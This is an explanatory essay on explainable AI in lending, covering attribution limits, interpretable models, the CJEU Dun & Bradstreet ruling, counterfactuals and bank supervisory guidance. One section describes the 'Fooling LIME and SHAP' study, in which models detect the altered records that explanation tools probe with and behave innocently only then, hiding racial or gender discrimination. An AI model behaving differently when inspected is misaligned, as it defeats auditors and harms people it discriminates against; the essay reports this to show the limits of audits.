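
Cutting her card use to 45% lowers her risk under model A and raises it under model B. The attribution is 5 points in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which model she faces.

The general theorem makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant, with at least part of the reference population outside the range she is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near her and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the applicant. Its *sensitivity* and *specificity*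 are its guaranteed chances of being right in each of the two cases, whichever model in the class the lender uses. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

If the rule is guaranteed to recognise 80% of the cases where paying down the card helps, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 20% of the cases where paying it down hurts, so its guarantee is no better than that of a coin weighted to land on "helps" 80% of the time.

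These are worst-case guarantees, and the explanation methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approvals, and tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering an input slightly would raise the output. SHAP did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. The tabular networks were small, so the results don't give an error rate for a bank's model.

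Many lenders could rule out model B by constraining the model so that higher card use never lowers the predicted risk, as Nair and colleagues did with overdue accounts. The applicant would then know from the constraint that cutting her card use can't raise her predicted risk. She still couldn't learn from the attribution whether a small cut would help, because a third model could predict the same risk for any card use between 45% and 55% and still give card use the same 5 points.

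Despite the theorem, SHAP values still correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the reference population, which is roughly what a US refusal notice is about. Someone who wants to know the effect of a change should make it in the data and rerun the model. A single run is enough for one applicant and one proposed change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply.

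### When the explainer has something to hide

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. To test what a dishonest lender could do, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated as crudely as possible while their explanations looked innocent.

The researchers exploited the way both methods alter records. LIME, in the version they tested, adds random noise to a person's data, and SHAP mixes in values from background records. Many of the resulting records don't resemble any real person's, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. Their disguised model ran the detector first, then based its decision on race or gender alone if the record looked real and on a harmless decoy input if it looked altered. Because LIME and SHAP rely mainly on altered records, their explanations named the decoy.

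| Dataset | Cases | What really decided | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions still matching the biased rule in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The "fooled" columns give the share of test cases in which the decoy ranked first in the explanation or, for SHAP, in which race or gender no longer did. The model disguised against LIME still made every decision the biased rule would have made. The one disguised against SHAP did not, because the detector misclassified some real people's records as altered and the model then treated those people fairly. With two decoys, the attack on SHAP worked in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

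The experiment shows that an explanation with no sign of bias doesn't rule out discrimination when the model's owner has a motive to cheat. It is not evidence that any lender has done this. A reviewer with access to the code could find the detector, and anyone who compared the model's decisions across racial groups in the real data would have seen the bias at once. Researchers have since worked on defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025).

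A lender can influence its explanations through ordinary choices of explanation method, settings, model and reference data, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Each choice may be defensible, so there is no misconduct to discover. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom the two models agreed. On the German Credit dataset, a typical model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of one trained on random labels.

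Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful in cooperative settings, where everyone wants the model to improve, but trivial or harmful where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. They add that an outside examiner can't check an explanation without the ability to run the model. An examiner who can run it should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly.

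This argument is strong for a regulator but weaker for the refused applicant, who can't run the model and has only the letter. Rules can also reduce the lender's freedom by prescribing a method and a comparison group in advance. Regulation B's commentary does this in part, but it leaves the lender a choice of comparison group.

Even an honest and accurate explanation may not help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes this argument about LIME, counterfactual explanations and a related method. Advice on how to qualify next time takes for granted that the model was right and the applicant would have defaulted. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that would help her:

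- Equally good models disagree about her. If the lender could have trained ten equally accurate models and six would have approved her, the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice.
- The lender holds a wrong fact about her, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The model ignored something that should override its prediction, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job.

An explanation of the one model that rejected her doesn't explain the other nine, and it can't account for a contract that wasn't in the model's input. It can help her find wrong facts in her file, because it shows which entries to check first.

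### Rudin's case for readable models

Many of these problems arise because nobody can understand the model directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should therefore use inherently interpretable models. She argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the person affected by a decision can't tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

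She also argues that a judge who knows something the model doesn't, such as unusually grave circumstances of the crime, can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score, and that complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

She mainly argues that people give up much less accuracy than they think when they use simpler models. She finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models on well-prepared structured data with meaningful inputs. Her criminal-justice example is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of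 COMPAS. Anyone can also see that the model takes the defendant's sex into account, and can object to that.

The comparison with COMPAS is more of an argument against secrecy than against complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. She also cites studies that bear more directly on complexity, in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones.

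The credit evidence is more detailed. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, released data on home equity credit lines for a competition. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, compared many models on that data. The table shows their accuracy on records held back from training, and their AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer.

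| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Interpretable single-layer scorecard | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined), prepared inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network, prepared inputs | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression, original inputs | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| Short set of rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |

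The researchers prepared the inputs by converting each number into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an external risk score was below 64. The top four models are tied, because the differences in their accuracy are far smaller than the variation of about two percentage points between test samples. Preparing the inputs raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points, a bigger effect than that of choosing between an interpretable model and a complex one.

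### How real is the gap, and who can read the model?

The last row of the table shows why models shouldn't be compared on accuracy alone. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, reports a model for the same FICO data with only two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model, a difference of about 200 more wrong predictions in every 10,000 applications. *Holistic Approach* tested the same rule-learning method and found that it was also much worse at ranking people by risk (0.621 against 0.806). A lender that sets interest rates according to risk can't do so with rules that sort applicants into just two groups.

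The accuracy gap between simple and complex models is larger on other tasks. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in recognising images, although she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models. Her claim about simple models concerns structured data, so it doesn't cover a system that reads customers' letters. Even for loans, results from FICO's 23 inputs don't show how much accuracy a lender with millions of records and hundreds of inputs would lose by using a simpler model. Interpretable models also take more expert work to build, which adds to salary costs.

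Rudin suggests forbidding a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These reports would provide the missing evidence about the accuracy gap, and a regulator could require them without first deciding who is right about it.

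Critics also doubt that "interpretable" models are readable once they grow. The two-layer FICO model converts 23 inputs into points, combines the points into ten subscores, and combines those into a final risk. For one input alone, an applicant with a low external risk score gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. The full model has far more parts than the seven or so items that people can keep in mind.

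Even small models can be hard to interpret. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) questions whether people can understand logistic regression, the usual basis of a credit scorecard, and tests a version with straight-line approximations. Logistic models are difficult because they add up log odds, while people think in probabilities. One extra unit of log odds raises a 50% risk to 73%, but a 5% risk only to about 12.5%. A reader who knows a coefficient therefore can't tell how much it changes an applicant's risk without knowing the applicant's other inputs.

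These objections weaken the claim that people can understand such models at a glance. But an auditor with a calculator can still check any refusal from start to finish, which they can't do with a bank's LIME-based letter to a customer. That is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model when accuracy is about equal.

A simpler model doesn't solve every problem in this section. A lender with a perfectly readable scorecard still has to choose a comparison group before it can rank the reasons. Correlated inputs are also a problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* finds the most extreme imbalance in the lasso, a form of regression that drops redundant inputs and can give one of two correlated inputs all the weight and the other none. Two equally accurate scorecards can therefore attribute a decision to different inputs.

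### What attributions are still good for

Attributions are most useful to someone who can test what they suggest. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this. A developer who sees such a pattern can cover the word, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

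The rerun is necessary because attributions can highlight the wrong features. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that a feature's importance score depends on how conspicuous the feature is, rather than how much information it carries about the answer. A highlighted watermark may therefore be a shortcut the model uses or just an eye-catching patch.

Attributions can also reveal that a model uses an input it shouldn't, but they can't rule it out. If a model never reads an applicant's gender, exact SHAP values for gender are zero, provided the program fills in unknown inputs without favouring records that resemble the applicant's. A clearly non-zero value therefore proves that the model uses gender somewhere. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores gender, because effects can cancel out and, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated, a model's owner can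 hide them. Nor does a value of zero for race rule out that the model uses postcode as a proxy for it. To check for that, a reviewer has to compare decisions across groups.

A third use is comparing versions of a model. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model and explains the same 1,000 applicants with both versions, using the same background sample, method and settings. If the average contribution of card use doubles, the validators know to investigate how the new version uses that input, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed. They should first retrain the old version several times on the same data to measure how much the attributions vary between training runs. They should also add up the contributions of closely correlated inputs, because weight can shift between total debt and card balance without any real change in how the bank treats its customers.

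## CK v Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: what a person refused by a score must be told

US lenders have to name the factors that counted against a refused applicant, but not explain how they counted. European law requires more, and the leading case on how much more concerns a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments to other firms. CK wanted to know how the company had assessed her. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

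### A good score and a refusal

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything else. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that CK could not tell from this information how the company had arrived at its prediction. The company told her nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court.

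That court had to say exactly what the company owed her, so it asked an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

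She had good reason to check it, because the information she received, including the score, showed her to be a very good credit risk, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. An explanation that leads to the opposite result can't accurately describe the decision, even if "equal weighting" sounds reasonable.

### What the Court demanded

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text uses a word for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish put more weight on importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the information's purpose, which is to help people use their Article 22 rights to contest an automated decision and give their own view. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded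 that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result.

The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because a layperson could not follow them. Complexity does not excuse a company from this duty, so a lender must still give an explanation even if nobody understands its neural network.

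This gives CK only part of the expert's list. She can obtain the data about her under the general right of access, and she can obtain the credit profile that the phone operator received. If the company did produce two conflicting results, it must explain the difference. Disclosing the formula alone would not meet its duty, and the Court quoted official guidelines under which the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm. But the Vienna court had thought that only the expert's full list would let anyone verify the explanation. The word "actually" requires the company's explanation to be faithful, but CK has little means of checking whether a short one is. A data protection authority is better placed to check, since it can demand whatever information it needs from the company.

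Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, though it can't withhold everything.

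German courts have since applied the right to actual scores. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affected the score, in what way and with what weight, and that general information about the method is not enough. The agency's trade secrets did not defeat the claim. Elena Dubovitskaya, a German law professor, had taken a similar view in statworx's interview *The Role of Explainable AI (XAI) in EU Law Compliance* (2025), saying that firms must tell people the main factors and their weighting, but not the full algorithm.

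A factor's "weight" is less definite than these formulations suggest, because it depends on the comparison group, as the loan example showed. A lender could comply with an order to disclose weights and still choose which factor ranks highest by changing the group. Courts could prevent this by also requiring the lender to name the comparison group.

### When a score counts as a decision

The right in Article 15(1)(h) depends on Article 22, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had made the decision to refuse CK. The CJEU had dealt with this problem 15 months earlier in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and had paused CK's case until then.

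In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision, provided that the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Whether a score meets this condition depends on how lenders use it in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

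The other argument, a practical one, was that nobody could fulfil the applicant's right to an explanation if the score were only a preparatory step. The agency would owe no explanation because it would have made no decision. The lender would owe one but couldn't give it because, as the law firm Matheson summarises the Court's reasoning (*CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*), it generally doesn't have the information.

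The SCHUFA case then returned to the Wiesbaden court that had referred it. In November 2025, that court found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained the factors and weights behind the claimant's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland notes that the regional data protection authority had earlier declined to act because it thought SCHUFA's answers were sufficient. In CK's case, the City of Vienna had likewise accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate. This is a weakness in a system that relies on authorities to check what the applicant can't.

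### What a ten-euro contract shows about significance

CK would have paid €240 over two years, far too little to be material to a bank or an auditor. The CJEU did not rule on the threshold for a "similarly significant" effect, so the case does not establish that the threshold is extremely low. A final Austrian decision of 2019 had already established that the company owed CK an explanation, and the CJEU was asked what that explanation must contain. The Court assumed, without explaining why, that a decision of this kind can have such an effect.

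The price of a phone contract is a poor measure of how much a refusal affects the customer, who may need a phone for work and may face the same score at the next operator. The GDPR's preamble uses the same example as the ICO, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and sets no minimum amount.

Once a decision is significant enough that the company must explain it, the judgment doesn't require a longer or more exact explanation for a mortgage than for a phone contract. The stakes could still matter when an authority weighs a trade secret against the person's interests, because the weighing has to be proportionate.

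Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since ruled that there must at least be a real decision. In 2021 a man asked a credit agency for the data it held about him, and the data protection authority later ordered the agency to explain its scoring too. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019 and could use such scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ruled for him because retailers commonly treat such scores as decisive. The highest court overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that the company made any particular decision about him, or how it affected him, and the mere possibility of harm was not enough.

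German courts of first instance have been more generous to claimants on a related question, how heavily lenders rely on scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 judgment in which a Bamberg court inferred from the score's commercial use and from letters by the claimant's banks that the score had played a determining role. Under the Austrian approach, being refused a contract worth €10 a month can be enough for a claim under Article 15(1)(h), but someone who wants to know why her score is low before she applies for anything has no such claim. A customer whom a web shop offers fewer ways to pay without telling her will also find it hard to claim, since she may never learn that a decision was made.

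### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanation that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one, without requiring the company to disclose its model.

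Their method searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have produced the outcome she wanted. If *x* is her record and *x′* an altered one, it looks for the *x′* that the model would approve and that has the smallest distance from *x*, for example

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where *k* runs over the inputs and MAD (the median absolute deviation) measures how much each input typically varies between people. Dividing by it stops an input from dominating merely because its numbers are large.

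In the loan example, the counterfactual found by the search is low debt, which would lower the applicant's risk to 16% and get her the loan. Without the missed payment, her risk would be 20% and the lender would still refuse her, even though that payment was the larger reason in the first attribution. The counterfactual corrects the false impression that this attribution could give her. It also needs no comparison group, because it compares her actual details only with a changed version of them.

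Finding the closest counterfactual requires a measure of distance. Suppose another applicant owes €12,000 and earns €30,000, and the model would approve her if she owed €9,000 or if she earned €36,000. In euros, the change in debt is smaller. But if the formula divides each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the MAD is €2,000 for debt and €8,000 for income, the change in debt counts as 1.5 units and the change in income as 0.75, so the formula selects the higher income. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that the result also depends on which inputs the program is allowed to vary. Bordt and colleagues found that a great many counterfactuals are often valid. The lender chooses which ones to send.

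Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because the applicant can't act on them. He can't undo a missed payment, for instance. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it would have approved his loan if he were 50 or younger. He can't change his age, but he could use that answer to argue that the lender discriminates by age. A lender that leaves out everything the applicant can't change makes its letters more practical but may also remove the evidence he needs most.

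A counterfactual is weaker evidence that a decision was wrong than it appears. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who owes €12,000 but would have approved her at €11,990. If applicants that similar should get the same answer, the model has made a mistake. But *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves that this establishes only an error somewhere nearby, which could be the approval at €11,990. Sometimes a sharp line is also justified, such as refusing a 17-year-old but approving an 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

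The paper instead favours limited "what-if" access, which would let people put their own alternative values into the model. It says the GDPR arguably already entitles them to this access, and to information about whether equally good models would have decided differently. The claim about access fits the CJEU's hint quite well. The claim about other models is harder to reconcile with the judgment, which concerns the procedure the company actually applied, and the company never applied those models. The paper acknowledges that enough what-if queries could expose a proprietary model.

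Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also thinks counterfactuals might suit the CJEU's ruling. A single counterfactual is probably not enough, though. "You would have been approved with less debt" does not tell the loan applicant that the lender also used her payment record, and the Court wants her to understand which data counted. The lender could come much closer with a letter of a few sentences, stating that it used her debts and her payment record, put her risk at 40% against a limit of 18%, would have approved her with low debt, and would still have refused her even without the missed payment. The letter would not disclose the formula or any attribution.

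### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Two newer laws contain their own rights to an explanation, with different triggers.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
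| What the person can learn | The logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, which can be the credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |

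The directive dates from 2023, and its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Its trigger is much easier to meet, because automated processing need only be "involved". A lender can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each refusal, and the applicant doesn't have to show that the loan mattered to her. She can also ask for human intervention, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. But the directive covers consumer credit, and an ordinary phone contract, in which the customer pays each month for that month's service, would generally fall outside it, so CK would still need the GDPR.

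Article 86 of the AI Act covers the decision as a whole and the AI system's part in it, while the GDPR right and the directive cover the logic of the processing. A bank could arguably satisfy Article 86 by explaining that the score decided the outcome and that high debt was the main element, without describing how the model combines its inputs. Górski thinks the article does not apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. That seems correct for a loan. It is less clear for a phone contract where an employee considers the score but does not rely heavily on it, because neither the GDPR right nor the directive would then apply, and the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

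Article 86's start date is uncertain. The AI Act originally set it for 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A cautious lender would prepare to answer requests for explanation now.

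### Technical explanation or justification?

Górski doubts that any of these rights will help applicants if lenders answer with the output of tools such as SHAP. He argues that engineers designed those tools for other engineers, and that a lender that passes the results on to customers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. He wants the law to require a justification as well, meaning the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the outcome.

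He takes courts as his model for explanation. People expect a judge to give reasons that others can examine, which philosophers call the context of justification. They don't expect her to describe her neurons firing or her mood, which belong to the context of discovery. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, he thinks a bank that buys a score shouldn't be able to say simply that the score decided the application.

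The comparison shows that an attribution doesn't explain why the lender considers an input relevant at all. Under the European guidelines that the CJEU cites, a company should already explain this, along with the categories of data and how it builds and uses a profile. But a judge's reasons carry weight partly because a higher court can overturn a badly reasoned judgment. A lender's letter normally faces no such review, so the lender may write a persuasive argument that has little to do with the score. CK had already received an account that made her look creditworthy. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit false statements. Without a check against the scoring model, this could make unfaithful letters cheaper to produce and more convincing.

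The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" guards against this, at least in principle. Górski does not discuss the judgment in CK's case, which already rejects the bare formulas he objects to. The rest of his proposal is best understood as an addition, in which the lender first establishes what moved the score and then explains why that is a good reason to refuse. He accepts that staff may use technical tools for the first step. This brings him closer than his title suggests to Mike (2026), who argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that explainable AI is essential for meeting the GDPR's transparency duties.

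His evidence that people can't use technical explanations is also somewhat indirect. It comes largely from lawyers, who struggled when researchers showed them text and highlighted the parts that had influenced a classifier. A sentence about how much less debt would have secured a loan is much easier to understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) is more relevant because it asked legal experts what they expected from explanations of a credit decision, but they weren't people who had been refused credit either.

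A 2026 review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber examined the academic literature meant to connect explainable AI with the law and, according to SmarterArticles, found that most of it fails to do so. That is a reason to distrust a vendor who relies on such papers to call a tool "GDPR-compliant", but it doesn't show that the connection is impossible. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived requirements for explanation methods from separate areas of European law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods* takes a similar approach to the AI Act. A legal expert translated the Act's duties into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and the researchers ranked methods against them. Such a ranking can help a lender choose a tool, but a highly ranked method can still produce a misleading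 letter if the lender picks an unsuitable comparison group or an impractical counterfactual.

*An Uninterpretable Right* makes the more fundamental objection that rights to an explanation offer false reassurance, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. For a credit score, the mismatch is real but limited. The lender can rerun the model to establish that lower debt would have changed the decision, which is a causal fact about the model. This doesn't show that paying off the debt would make the applicant more likely to repay the new loan, because the model has learned only that people with less debt default less often. She needs to know which of these claims the lender is making, since it can truthfully make the first without knowing whether the second is true.

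## Bank and insurance supervisors: how the importance of a use sets the explanation required

Bank and insurance supervisors want to know whether a firm understands the model that makes thousands of its decisions, which a letter explaining one refusal does not show. They expect more understanding where more of the business depends on the model. US bank supervisors have taken this approach since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as more principles-based.

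### Effective challenge

Both versions rely on effective challenge, in which independent experts examine a model and can get it changed. Suppose a bank wants to replace its credit scorecard with a neural network. A validator runs both on last year's 50,000 applications and finds that they give different decisions on 4,000. The bank was using the scorecard at the time, and it approved 2,500 of those applicants, so she can check whether they repaid. The other 1,500 never got a loan, so she has no repayment records to check whether the network is right to approve them. She asks the developers why the network approves these applicants. If they don't know, effective challenge means that she can get the network restricted to small loans or kept out of use.

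According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, business staff were supposed to be able to question a model's assumptions under the 2011 guidance when its outputs made no sense. The 2026 text from the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies does not use the word "explainability", but it gives banks several ways to establish that a model's design is sound. Validators can examine the theory behind the model, though the agencies think "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. Because they wrote "or", a bank could benchmark a model that nobody can explain against models that people understand, and validate it that way.

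How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on how material the model is, and either its exposure or its purpose can make it material. If neither does, the bank may need only to record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The agencies give no numerical thresholds, so each bank sets its own.

The guidance isn't binding either. The Federal Reserve letter that introduces it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that can't explain a material model therefore breaks no rule under the guidance, but it will be in a weak position if the model fails.

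### The US exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. They say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

The footnote's wording suggests that a bank needs to design its own controls for language models, because the agencies still expect controls but no longer offer a template for them. A bank could also read the footnote as relief, since its validators would no longer have to put a language model through tests designed for models that estimate a number, and staff could start using a tool that drafts emails without months of paperwork. That relief is smaller than it looks, because the agencies would not have criticised a bank for departing from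 the guidance even if it had covered language models.

It is also unclear what the agencies excluded, because they define neither "generative" nor "agentic". If an agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The harder case is a language model that reads an applicant's file and returns a single probability of default. It fits the guidance's definition of a model because it produces a quantitative estimate, but the technology is generative, so a bank could argue either that the guidance applies or that it doesn't.

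Large banks seem to be cautious about AI in practice, though the evidence comes from London. In late 2025 the Bank of England held roundtables with insurers, UK banks and global systemically important banks (those whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system). Participants said their risk departments were wary of AI, which could delay its use (Bank of England, 2026). At a June meeting, members of an industry panel noted that firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under the UK's rules (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The panel includes employees of JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs and HSBC, who speak for themselves rather than for their employers.

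This doesn't show what the same banks do in New York. But a US bank's London subsidiary may have to list its language models in its UK inventory regardless of the American footnote, and the bank would probably gain little from controlling a tool in one country but not in another.

### How Britain, Canada and others rate opaque models

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, makes explainability part of a model's rating in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023). Since May 2024 the principles have applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each bank rates every model's materiality, based on its size (the exposure, market value or number of customers) and its importance to the bank's decisions. The bank also rates the model's complexity, and this rating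 can rise if people find the model hard to understand in non-technical terms. The higher a model's rating, the more rigorously and frequently the bank validates it.

Banks complained during the consultation that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wanted them to consider too many factors. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's reply, let each bank choose the factors relevant to complexity. The PRA has since become firmer, and its slides for a meeting with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), call explainability and interpretability key factors.

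The slides also show a weakness of self-assessment. Some banks had policies that rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed AI models as low in complexity. A bank's own rating can determine how much explanation it prepares, so it saves itself work by underrating a model. It can also rate ten small models as minor without noticing that they all use the same technique and would share any flaw in it.

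The authority warns that SHAP charts and similar tools, which a bank might attach to an opaque model in the hope of a lower complexity rating, are likely to mislead. It relies on work by two Bank of England researchers, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who argue in *Explainability in machine learning* that attribution tools depend on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold. The main assumption is that inputs are uncorrelated. The slides show a test on data where the researchers knew each variable's true importance. They applied four explanation methods to four kinds of model, and in three of the 16 combinations, the variable ranked second was truly 35th or 36th.

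The test is a little harsh on the explanation methods. If the model does rely on the 35th variable, perhaps because it is correlated with an important one, then the explanation is faithful and the error is in the model. A validator would still want to know that, but she can't tell from the chart alone whether the model is strange or the explanation is bad.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final text of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers and trust companies. Each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and the possible effect on customers. The US definition of materiality doesn't include the effect on customers, only the bank's own business. A model used to decide small sums for many people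 could therefore be rated higher in Canada than in the United States.
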